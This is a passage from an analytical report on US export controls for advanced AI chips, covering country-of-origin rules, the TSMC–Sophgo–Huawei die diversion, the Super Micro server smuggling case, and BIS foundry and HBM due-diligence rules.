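If Nvidia shipped Korean memory to Phoenix and then on to Taiwan with the dies, BIS could treat the memory as it treated the foreign parts from Gloucester. The accelerator might then be a US-origin item, even though its components would be unchanged. The outcome would depend heavily on whether the interposer counts as foreign content. On a literal reading, an interposer made inside the packaging plant might not count, because nobody ships it there. Elsewhere in the order, however, BIS refers more broadly to content "sourced from outside the U.S.", which would include it.

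A company could also easily plan around a test that depends on shipping routes. If it wanted its product to count as foreign-made, it could have its suppliers send foreign parts directly to the foreign plant. Wiggin and Dana ask what BIS would do if key foreign parts arrived this way, and the order does not provide an answer.

A simple processor without HBM is more like the implanters, since the die accounts for most of its value and the foreign plant mainly assembles and tests it. AMD's EPYC server processors are harder to classify because their input/output die comes from another fab. If that fab is in Taiwan, the processor contains a foreign part it cannot work without. BIS has not said whether it would judge the foreign content by its value or by its importance to the product.

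No such doubt applies to a wafer sent from an American fab to a foreign packaging plant. Supply Chain Dive reports that the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid a $500,000 penalty in 2024 for sending $17.1 million worth of wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the Entity List.

### Where customs officials think a chip comes from

The customs test that BIS rejected would probably give the United States a stronger claim to an accelerator whose dies were made in Arizona, because US customs officials applying that test to chips now usually find that the decisive transformation takes place in the fab.

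US customs officials used to hold that assembly gave a chip a new origin. They ruled in 1980 that it did, because a bare die was of no use until someone mounted, wired and sealed it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of origin marking requirements for integrated circuits* (1990) applied this reasoning to Japanese wafers that Sharp planned to have cut and assembled in South Korea, Hong Kong or the United States, and treated the finished chips as products of whichever country did the assembly.

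U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024) explains the change. The agency still looks for the step that makes a chip functional, but holds that modern front-end fabrication is that step and that packaging is comparatively minor. The ruling concerned chips designed and packaged in China but fabricated in Japan or Taiwan, and the agency found that they originated in the country where they were fabricated. In another ruling, on radio chips, the agency called the package a "mechanical carrier" for the die.

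AMD obtained the ruling on the products closest to an AI accelerator. In *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered Ryzen and EPYC processors with several dies, fabricated in the United States or Taiwan and packaged in China, Malaysia or Taiwan. It decided that their country of origin is where the dies were fabricated. It did not say which country that would be for a processor containing dies from both the United States and Taiwan.

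The AMD ruling applies only to the products it describes, and they contain no HBM. An importer could argue that a Blackwell die becomes a working processor only when a packaging plant joins it to a second, identical die and to memory, although AMD's computing dies also rely on a separate die to reach memory, and this did not change the result. So an accelerator with Arizona dies could well be American for customs purposes and foreign-made under the EAR. The implanters may have been the reverse, since ArentFox Schiff points out that customs officials might have considered them South Korean.

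A complete server's country of origin can also differ from the country where it was assembled. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) concerns a GB300 rack that a Pegatron company assembles in Mexico from Taiwanese compute trays. For most tariff purposes the rack is a product of Taiwan, because the trays do the computing and putting them in a rack does not transform them. The rack still qualifies for preferential treatment under the North American trade agreement. The agency accepted the trays' Taiwanese origin as given and did not ask where their dies came from. Import figures may therefore list a server from Mexico as Mexican or Taiwanese, depending on how much work the Mexican plant does, which makes them even less useful for tracing dies made in Arizona.

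China also determines a chip's origin by where its wafer was fabricated. On 11 April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare that location as the origin, whether or not the chip was packaged. SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules, the China Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025) reports that the association based this on a Chinese customs rule, under which origin depends on a change in a product's four-digit tariff code. Packaging does not ordinarily change a chip's code, because dies and finished chips both come under heading 8542. The association is state-backed but is not the customs authority, so its notice is good evidence of Chinese practice rather than a regulation.

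Under the notice, American companies that have their chips made abroad, such as Qualcomm, would escape China's retaliatory tariffs, Baptista and Pan reported for Reuters. Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* reported that chips Texas Instruments and Intel fabricate in the United States would face a 125% tariff wherever they were packaged. By the same reasoning, a processor with an Arizona die would have faced the tariff even if it was packaged in Taiwan, while an identical one with a Taiwanese die would not. Wency Chen wrote in the South China Morning Post that this could undermine President Trump's plan to bring manufacturing back to America. Beijing could therefore penalise American production based on where the fab was, at least for chips that Washington still allowed China to buy.

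### The legal weight of a settlement

No judge has ruled on BIS's reading of "US-origin" in this case, because Applied Materials admitted the conduct and gave up its rights to a hearing and to judicial review. The order has the same force as one issued after a full administrative hearing, but it binds only Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary. Another company accused on similar facts could still argue in court that BIS had misread its own regulations.

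The admission is weak evidence that BIS was right about the law. Applied Materials earned about 90% of its revenue abroad at the time of the shipments, so an immediate export ban could have cost it far more than the penalty. BIS imposed the maximum fine, so the company seems to have gained mainly a suspended ban and a promise that BIS would bring no further proceedings over the same transactions. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations in its announcement.

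The order is much better evidence of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will punish than of how a court would rule, and a cautious exporter will follow it regardless. Exporters also have few ways to get a firm answer in advance. Under part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), they may not rely on BIS's product classifications or advisory opinions to establish whether an item is subject to the EAR.

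BIS has since made the question less important for equipment going to SMIC. Fenwick, another law firm, notes that the agency later added a foreign direct product rule for such equipment, and Wiggin and Dana adds that some of it no longer has a de minimis level. BIS could take a similar step for AI chips by removing the de minimis level for products that contain advanced American dies. If a court then struck down the foreign direct product rule, an accelerator with Arizona dies would remain under US jurisdiction wherever its memory came from, but one with Taiwanese dies would not.

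## Cases in which chips escaped control after leaving the fab

Applied Materials knew that its machines were going to SMIC but was wrong about the law. TSMC made AI dies that ended up with Huawei after being ordered under another company's name. US law applied in both cases, but dies could reach Huawei this way even if everyone at the fab understood the rules.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

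Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, designs AI accelerators called Ascend. It had planned to have TSMC make them in 2020, but US controls cut off its access. The Ascend 910B has one compute die, and the newer 910C combines two of these dies with high-bandwidth memory.

In autumn 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC then informed the US and Taiwanese governments. The die reportedly matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a chip designer in Xiamen linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* notes that Sophgo was not on the US list that restricted sales to Huawei. Sophgo denied ever having done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

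The physical evidence is strong. *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that TechInsights later took apart several samples of the 910C and again found TSMC dies. TSMC's annual report for 2024 confirms that the company notified both governments in October 2024, but it describes only one type of chip that "might have been diverted" to a restricted company and names neither Sophgo nor Huawei. How the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei is not public, and Sophgo has not withdrawn its denial.

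The number of dies is known only from estimates. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to the center's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the number at 2.9 million, from about $500 million worth of wafers bought through Sophgo. That would be enough for 800,000 910B chips and 1.05 million 910C chips. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* gives a figure of over 3 million, but it covers dies for Chinese firms in general and includes some that broke no US rule.

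Huawei probably had the dies packaged in China. CSIS reports that TSMC's chips went there and that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, but it does not name the plant. Two million dies would make a million 910Cs if every package worked, or about 750,000 if 75% did.

TechInsights found an older generation of HBM from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in the 910C. CSIS's industry sources said that before the American ban, Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. SemiAnalysis first estimated the stockpile at the 13 million stacks mentioned earlier, but Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* cites a later estimate of about 11.4 million.

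Either figure is close to the number of stacks the TSMC dies needed. The original estimate of 13 million stacks for 1.6 million 910Cs implies eight stacks per processor, or four per die, so 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks. Huawei therefore had enough memory to use nearly all the dies from Taiwan, but little left for those SMIC was making in China. Epoch AI now considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, so withholding memory could limit how many more processors Huawei made, although it could not recover the TSMC dies.

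### Investigations and penalties

The US Commerce Department began investigating TSMC in late 2024, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. That April, TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that TSMC might have to pay more than $1 billion. The amount is plausible because SemiAnalysis valued the wafers at about $500 million and BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions, as it did with Applied Materials.

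A week later, Patel and colleagues went further than Reuters and wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". BIS cannot have fined TSMC anything like that much by February 2026, because Seagate's $300 million was still the highest penalty in BIS's history then. No later fine or settlement appears to be public, although CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* found in September 2026 that penalties in general were rising.

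CSIS describes the shipments as a violation of US export controls. TSMC could dispute this, partly because the rule that covers foreign-made chips for Huawei applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that Huawei is involved. TSMC stresses in its annual report that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final users of its chips.

Not knowing about Huawei's role might not be a sufficient defence, because Sophgo is itself a Chinese company. Patel and colleagues estimate that a 910C has about a third of the performance of a Blackwell accelerator. That implies a total processing performance of about 12,000, or 6,000 for each of its two dies, which is above the 4,800 threshold in force since October 2023. On these rough numbers, sending the dies to China required a licence, whoever ordered them.

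### If TSMC had made the dies in Arizona

TSMC could not have made the 910B chips at its Phoenix fab, because the 910B uses a 7-nanometre process and the fab makes 4-nanometre chips. This example assumes that the fab had a suitable line.

The biggest difference would have been legal. A wafer made in Phoenix is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States, whatever TSMC knows about the customer. BIS would have had to show only that someone had exported the dies without the required licence, not that the Huawei rule applied to them. American investigators could also have searched the plant and questioned its staff without asking Taiwan. Prosecutors might have been able to add a charge of smuggling goods from the United States, which applies only to goods that have been there.

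It is much less clear that any of this would have stopped the shipment. The export declaration would have named Sophgo, which was not on any list. If the wafers had gone to Taiwan first, as other Phoenix wafers do, the declaration might have named only a packaging plant. Opening the box would not have helped, because a customs officer can't tell whose design is on a wafer by looking at it. TechInsights could make the match because it had a finished Huawei product to take apart, which didn't exist until after Huawei had received the dies.

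TSMC was better placed to notice because it had the design files for the die and had been due to make an Ascend chip before 2020. But it would have had the same files with a fab in Phoenix, and presumably the same people would have vetted Sophgo as a customer. An Arizona fab would therefore have made the case easier to punish, but only slightly easier to prevent.

### If TSMC had also packaged them

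TSMC would have known more about the chips' intended use if it had also packaged them. A bare die can pass for part of many products, but a packager has to know how many dies go into each processor, how much memory surrounds them and how they connect. Two large compute dies with eight HBM stacks are very hard to mistake for anything but a powerful AI accelerator. TSMC would also have received the memory for each order and could have compared the number of finished processors with what Sophgo, a fairly small company, could plausibly sell.

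None of that would have revealed Huawei's name. Sophgo could have presented the package as its own design, as it had done with the die.

The greater advantage would have come after the discovery. When TSMC cut off Sophgo in October 2024, it could stop new shipments but had no control over the dies already in China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calls this stock Huawei's "Die Bank" and estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs. If almost half were two-die 910Cs and a quarter of all packages failed, Huawei would have used about 1 million dies that year. That would have left 1.9 million dies unused at the end of the year if the estimate of 2.9 million is right, and about half the stock even if the officials' figure of just over 2 million is.

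This calculation leaves out processors finished before 2024 and assumes that all of that year's dies came from TSMC, errors that skew the result in opposite directions. But if TSMC had kept the dies in Taiwan and packaged them at the same pace, it could probably have withheld at least half of them, depriving Huawei of hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Instead, SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship another 805,000 Ascend processors in 2025, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC.

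TSMC would have had to refuse to deliver unpackaged dies, and a customer with access to another packager would have had good reason to object. This is less of a problem for Nvidia's dies from Phoenix, because they go to Taiwan for packaging anyway.

A packaging plant also checks only what the rules or its customers require. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung's HBM continued to reach China after the ban because a Taiwanese company packaged it with a cheap processor die. The ban covered loose memory but allowed finished chips below certain performance limits, and Chinese buyers could then recover the memory from those chips. If this account is right, the memory reached China because the packaging made its export permissible, not because the plant missed a diversion.

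### Servers that left the United States finished

Super Micro, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. The company is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

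The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. A company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, ordered servers containing H100, H200 and B200 accelerators as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1. A logistics firm repackaged them and sent them on to China, although nobody had a licence to send them there.

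The department alleges that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of them assembled in the United States, and that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Newspapers have generally described the case as a $2.5 billion diversion, which is broader than what the department alleges. At $400,000 for a server with eight accelerators, the invented price used earlier, $510 million would buy about 1,275 servers, or 10,200 accelerators.

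The United States had better physical custody of these accelerators than it has of an Arizona wafer. The dies in servers shipped that spring almost certainly came from Taiwan, since Nvidia's first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix dates from October 2025. The chips entered the United States already packaged, and Super Micro built them into servers there, so American officials could have counted complete, working machines before they left.

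That custody ended when the servers left for Taiwan, though their papers still appeared to be in order. The servers then passed through facilities owned by Super Micro, their American manufacturer, where they could have been checked again, but one of the accused was a senior manager in the company's Taiwan office. The servers left their declared route only after delivery to Company-1. From then on, US authorities had records placing them in Southeast Asia while they were on their way to China.

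According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted and undermined the audits. In August 2025 Super Micro's auditors inspected a warehouse stocked with non-working replica servers. The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection that December, about seven months after the spring shipments, and the defendants allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for it.

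An inspection abroad is therefore much less useful if the buyer knows about it in advance and the inspector only counts boxes. A machine would be harder to imitate if it had to pass a test that confirmed its identity. In this case, the more useful evidence came from surveillance footage of Sun and another broker preparing the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods from the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not prove what the others did or establish the amounts involved. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced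 the charges.

At the time, sales to most of Southeast Asia ordinarily needed no licence, so Company-1 could order servers without BIS reviewing the sale in advance. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS would ordinarily examine a buyer in Malaysia or Thailand before the servers left the United States, though convincing false documents might deceive BIS too.

### Losses at different stages

In a Florida case announced in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the Department of Justice charged four people living in the United States with conspiring to export Nvidia processors to China. The case concerns an intermediate stage of production, since the processors had been packaged but did not have to be part of a complete server to be useful.

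| Stage of loss | Case | What the buyer still needed | US custody before the loss | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the fab | Dies TSMC made for Sophgo | HBM, packaging, servers | None | Teardowns confirm the dies; Sophgo denies any link to Huawei |
| After packaging | Processors in the Florida case | Servers | Probably, as packaged processors | Criminal charges |
| After server assembly | Super Micro servers | A data centre | Yes, as finished machines | Criminal charges and one guilty plea |

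Chips that escape control right after leaving the fab are the least useful to most buyers, but they were by far the most valuable to Huawei. The wafers in the Sophgo case cost about $500 million, as did the servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025. The servers would have contained some 10,000 Nvidia accelerators. The wafers contained 2.9 million dies, enough to match the computing power of about 480,000 Blackwells by Patel and colleagues' ratio, or 360,000 if a quarter of the packages failed.

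Much of the difference comes from what the prices include. The price of an Nvidia server covers memory, packaging, assembly and Nvidia's large profit, while Huawei used its own design and had to pay for memory and packaging separately. Huawei also had to write software for its chips, whereas a buyer of diverted Nvidia servers can use Nvidia's software immediately.

Huawei received dies of its own design, for which it had a package, a memory supply and software. By contrast, someone who stole Blackwell dies between Phoenix and Taiwan would have to develop a package for another company's processor. That is a good reason to worry more about accelerators leaving the packaging plant than about wafers on their way to it.

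Controls have also worked before goods left the seller. In March 2026 the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* described an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. Nvidia said in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the would-be buyers had failed its checks and received no processors from it. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the case at least shows that a supplier can withhold finished chips from one suspicious customer without interrupting supplies to others.

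### What the known cases leave out

The Super Micro case alone shows that custody of chips at one step does not secure them at the next. The finished Super Micro servers were in the United States and the Sophgo dies were in Taiwan, and neither government's authority over the goods was in serious doubt. In both cases, the buyer named in the seller's records was apparently not the real one.

But the cases are very weak evidence of how common diversion is. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. Earlier, journalists at The Information had found at least eight smuggling networks, each with transactions worth more than $100 million, according to CSIS. Some of the defendants may have belonged to those networks. Nobody knows how many chips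 have been diverted in total, so neither count can be converted into a share of all diversion.

Charges may also become more frequent because investigators are looking harder. CSIS found in 2025 that BIS had fewer than 600 employees for all its work, of which chips are a small part. In October 2026, federal authorities arrested the owner of another California technology company over more than $300 million in servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Such an arrest doesn't show whether smuggling has grown or the government has got better at finding it.

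The incentive to smuggle also changes with the rules. While China could legally buy the A800 and H800, slightly weakened versions of Nvidia's best accelerators, there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to reporting that CSIS cites. The United States blocked those sales in October 2023, and prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began that month. Even if someone could measure the rate of diversion in one year, it would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in the next.

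Investigators are also more likely to find some kinds of loss than others. A TSMC die inside a Huawei processor is physical evidence that anyone with a laboratory and a sample can find. An Nvidia server in a Chinese data centre looks the same whether it arrived through Taiwan, Malaysia or Mexico, so investigators need shipping records, informants or an on-site inspection.

BIS agents also need help to carry out inspections abroad. In the joint statement, the two departments say that BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible export violations, in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, so it does not yet show that Megaspeed diverted anything.

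EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reviews five American prosecutions involving transit points in Southeast Asia. American prosecutors can most easily bring a case when the goods, the suspects or the money have been in the country. Company-1's payments, for example, passed through banks in New York. A server assembled in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia would probably never appear in an American indictment if nobody involved had an American office or bank account. Such cases therefore don't show that servers assembled in the United States are especially easy to divert.

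## Rules that use packaging and testing sites as checkpoints

US officials cannot watch every foreign plant that finishes AI chips, and the Super Micro case shows that an announced inspection may reveal little. So since late 2024, BIS has left more of the checking to the companies that finish the chips. Packagers may have to count transistors or memory stacks, and for some sales to China, an independent laboratory must test the finished chips in the United States.

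### Why it matters who packages a die

In October 2023 BIS told foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, to look more closely at any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, BIS concluded that this rough warning sign was not enough, because chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can also exceed the performance limits in 3A090.

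BIS was particularly concerned about dies that leave the foundry unpackaged. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, which would give the foundry no obvious reason to ask questions, and then pay an OSAT company to package it into a product that exceeded the 3A090 limits. BIS wrote that when a foundry does not control the final packaging, its chips are "at risk of being diverted and later packaged" into such products. The agency named no company, but it issued the rule on 16 January 2025, three months after TSMC reported that its dies might have reached Huawei.

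Even a foundry that packages a chip itself may not know how fast the chip will be. Its contract with the customer may forbid it to study the design files, and an engineer who has the files may still struggle to work out the chip's speed. BIS therefore based the rule on the process used to make the die, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors the finished package will contain, which the foundry can find out from the packager.

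### How a company clears a chip

The rule covers logic chips (processors, not memory) made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process. When a foundry or an OSAT company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the strictest category, and was designed for data centres. Nobody else in the supply chain faces this presumption. It covers many harmless products, including modern phone processors, and a company that can't overcome it must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip.

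The simplest way to overcome it is for an approved designer to state in a data sheet that its chip performs below the limits. The foundry can rely on that statement. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers with the rule, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Boeing and Mitsubishi.

BIS also accepts such statements from "authorized" designers, which it has not yet vetted. These designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country in group A:1 or A:5, have no parent company in China or another D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information about themselves. BIS meant this to be temporary. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has also had to apply for full approval, and it loses its authorized status 180 days after applying. A company that applied in mid-April and was still waiting for an answer in mid-October would have lost that status.

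A chip from any other designer needs an attested transistor count. The foundry can package the die itself, at a plant outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or an approved OSAT company can package it. Whichever company does so must attest that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS did not mention 2028, so read literally, the limit returns to 30 billion that year, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended.

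The first list of approved OSAT companies named 24, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. It omitted KYEC, which stress-tests Nvidia's accelerators. The omission does not affect Nvidia, because it is an approved designer and the packager does not have to vouch for its chips.

Foundries must also send BIS a quarterly report on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers, with product names and quantities. Each report includes a vetting form with 21 questions about the customer, such as whether it lacks a website, whether the order is too large for a company of its size, and whether any company in its ownership structure is headquartered in China. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes" answer, it must investigate further before going ahead.

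BIS does not require these reports for approved designers, whose identity it has less reason to doubt. The US government therefore gets no regular count under this rule of the Blackwell dies TSMC makes for Nvidia. TSMC has that information, and BIS could have asked for it.

### One die in two packages

Suppose a small company that is neither approved nor authorized designs a processor, and TSMC makes it on a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. BIS's basic method is to multiply this density by the area of the die, so a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors. These figures and those in the table are invented. The table assumes that TSMC or an approved OSAT company does the packaging outside China.

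| Contents of the package | Transistors counted | HBM | Presumption in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 250 mm² die | 25 billion | Yes | Overcome |
| Two 250 mm² dies | 50 billion | No | Remains |
| One 320 mm² die | 32 billion | No | Remains, but overcome in 2027 |
| One 320 mm² die, counted from the design file | 28 billion | Yes | Overcome |

The wafers for the one-die and two-die packages would be identical, so someone at the foundry who saw only the wafer could not tell which product it was for. The packager would have to know. The rule therefore uses information that often only the packager and the designer have.

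Multiplying density by area tends to overestimate the transistor count, because few designs fill the die as tightly as the process allows. BIS lets companies use this simple method to clear chips well below the limit, and design software for borderline cases, as in the last row.

A Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors, far above any of these limits. Nvidia could not use a data sheet to show that the chip falls below the 3A090.a threshold, because its performance is several times that threshold. The rule does not change the chip's status, since it was already controlled and Nvidia could already send its dies from Phoenix to Taiwan without a licence. A foundry that knows it is making AI chips for Nvidia learns nothing new from the presumption.

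The rule would have made more difference to the dies TSMC produced for Sophgo. Sophgo is headquartered in China, so it could not have become an approved or authorized designer, and TSMC could not have relied on its description of the chip. TSMC would have had to either apply for a licence to send the dies to China or ensure that it or an approved OSAT company packaged them and counted the transistors. A fab in Arizona would have had to follow the same procedure as one in Taiwan.

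### Whether a packager's word is good enough

An OSAT company that applies for BIS approval must disclose its owners and any ties to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips it expects to handle, and agree to let US officials inspect its sites. BIS can later suspend or revoke the approval. The inspections give the United States some of the benefits of physical custody at a plant in Taiwan or South Korea, although the local government could still object.

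The 24 companies on the first list did not go through this process. BIS chose them itself after vetting them with public and government information, and it promised to follow up with them to make sure they complied, so it is unclear whether all of them have agreed to inspections.

Losing approval would also hurt some companies much more than others. An OSAT company that mostly packages chips for Nvidia or AMD could carry on, since those designers can vouch for their own products. One that works for many small designers could lose much of its business.

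The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for over 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, asked for several changes to the rule. Its best argument was that the rule requires the OSAT company's statement too early. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs that statement before shipping the wafer, but the finished package it describes does not exist yet, so the OSAT company can only confirm what the customer plans to build.

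This weakens the check, because a dishonest customer can change its plans once the wafer has arrived, but the check still has some use. The OSAT company would notice if a customer that had ordered packages with one die now wanted two, and it would have a written statement to compare with the new order. The association proposed dropping the requirement for shipments to approved OSAT companies. Control would then depend entirely on the packager's conduct after the dies had left the foundry.

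The association also requested exemptions for products that pose little threat: chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, test chips that foundries make to check their own processes, and multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. Multi-project wafers usually yield only a few hundred dies of each design, and the association offered to accept a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer. Even if someone diverted all 600 dies, that would be a tiny number compared with the millions that reached Huawei.

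The association also wanted BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the transistor count. Chip designers add these non-functional transistors to keep the surface of a die even during manufacturing. The association asked BIS to confirm that subsidiaries of approved companies are approved too. That could matter to SPIL, which packages Nvidia's accelerators and is not on the first list, although its parent ASE is. The association also asked about approved OSAT companies' plants in China. BIS requires a foundry that does its own packaging to do it outside the D:5 countries, but the provision for approved OSAT companies does not include that condition.

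The association represents companies that would save money under a looser rule, and some of its members are on the approved lists. But its technical points are easy to verify, and they suggest that BIS wrote parts of the rule in a hurry. Under one paragraph of the regulation, for example, companies must presume that a chip is controlled if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but BIS's accompanying explanation shows that the presumption was meant for chips with more.

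### Fewer designers can rely on a packager

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that a packager's count was no longer sufficient for some customers. It reduced the number of ways that designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence can overcome the presumption. Its stated aim was to give the US government oversight of companies in certain countries that have their advanced chips made elsewhere. The bureau's press release credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

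*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), in the South Korean electronics newspaper ETNews, explains that transistor counts by a foundry or an approved OSAT company no longer clear a chip if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Such a chip now needs a statement from an approved or authorized designer. A company headquartered in Singapore cannot become authorized, so it has to persuade BIS to approve it.

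According to ETNews, the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and dividing AI processors into chips with few enough transistors to pass the count. A packager would have difficulty detecting this, because it can count the transistors in each package accurately without knowing who owns the customer or that the customer will connect hundreds of packages in a Chinese data centre.

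Much of the burden falls on honest designers in these countries. ETNews reports that mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status relied on transistor counts, and that Samsung and five other South Korean companies are on the OSAT list. A Malaysian firm with a 10-billion-transistor chip for factory machines could previously have had any of those six companies clear the chip based on its transistor count. Until BIS approves the firm, a foundry must treat that chip as an AI accelerator and apply for a licence to send it to Malaysia.

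### Memory on its way to a packaging plant

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made HBM a controlled product a month before it issued the foundry rule. The control covers HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the amount of data the memory can move per second divided by the area of the stack. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) notes that, according to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded this level. A typical HBM3E stack moves roughly 1,200 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 11.

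Exporting HBM to China, Macau or another D:5 country requires a licence, but shipping South Korean memory to Taiwan for a Blackwell accelerator doesn't. These controls therefore don't restrict the packaging of Nvidia's dies from Phoenix, but they show what BIS can ask of a packaging plant when it distrusts the customer.

Packaging also changes the legal status of the memory. Once a plant has joined HBM to a processor, the HBM control no longer applies if the "dominant function" of the combined chip is processing. Control then depends on whether the processor exceeds the limits for AI chips. This exclusion keeps BIS from applying two sets of limits to every accelerator, but it also creates a loophole for the trade Patel and colleagues described, in which HBM is packaged with cheap processor dies.

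BIS could argue that adding a nominal processor does not make processing the dominant function. It anticipated a similar workaround by specifying that HBM stays controlled if the only logic attached to it is a memory-control interface. But an export official would still have to decide the main function of a particular chip, and a packaging plant that wanted the business would have little reason to ask for that decision.

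License Exception HBM lets sellers ship the least advanced HBM, with a density below 3.3, to Chinese customers without a licence. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires the seller to have its headquarters in the United States or an A:5 country and no ultimate parent in a D:5 country. If the memory is going to China, the company that designed the finished chip must buy it directly. The seller must send it straight to the packaging site, not to a distributor, and the finished chip must normally stay below the 3A090 limits.

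The route the finished chips take depends on who runs the packaging site. A packager with its headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or another country in group A:5 or A:6, and no ultimate parent in a D:5 country, can send them directly to the designer. It must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and say where it sent the chips, and BIS can ask for the record. Any other packager must return the chips to the memory seller, who checks them and forwards them to the customer. BIS (2024) explained in a notice to exporters that this lets the seller confirm that nobody has diverted the memory.

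If a South Korean company sends 10,000 stacks to a packager in the second group, for chips that use four stacks each, it should get 2,500 chips back. If more than 1% of the stacks are missing, which here means more than 25 chips, the company must find out why before it forwards the chips or sends any more memory. If it cannot explain the shortfall, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of discovering it.

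Packaging plants spoil some of their chips, so a shortfall in the count doesn't prove theft. If 3% failed in this example, 75 chips and 300 stacks would be missing with nothing stolen, and the seller would have to examine the plant's scrap or believe its explanation. About a quarter of the packages failed at the plant that packaged Huawei's 910C. At that rate, a thief could hide many stacks among the rejects. The count is therefore a good check only once a plant has learned to package chips with few failures.

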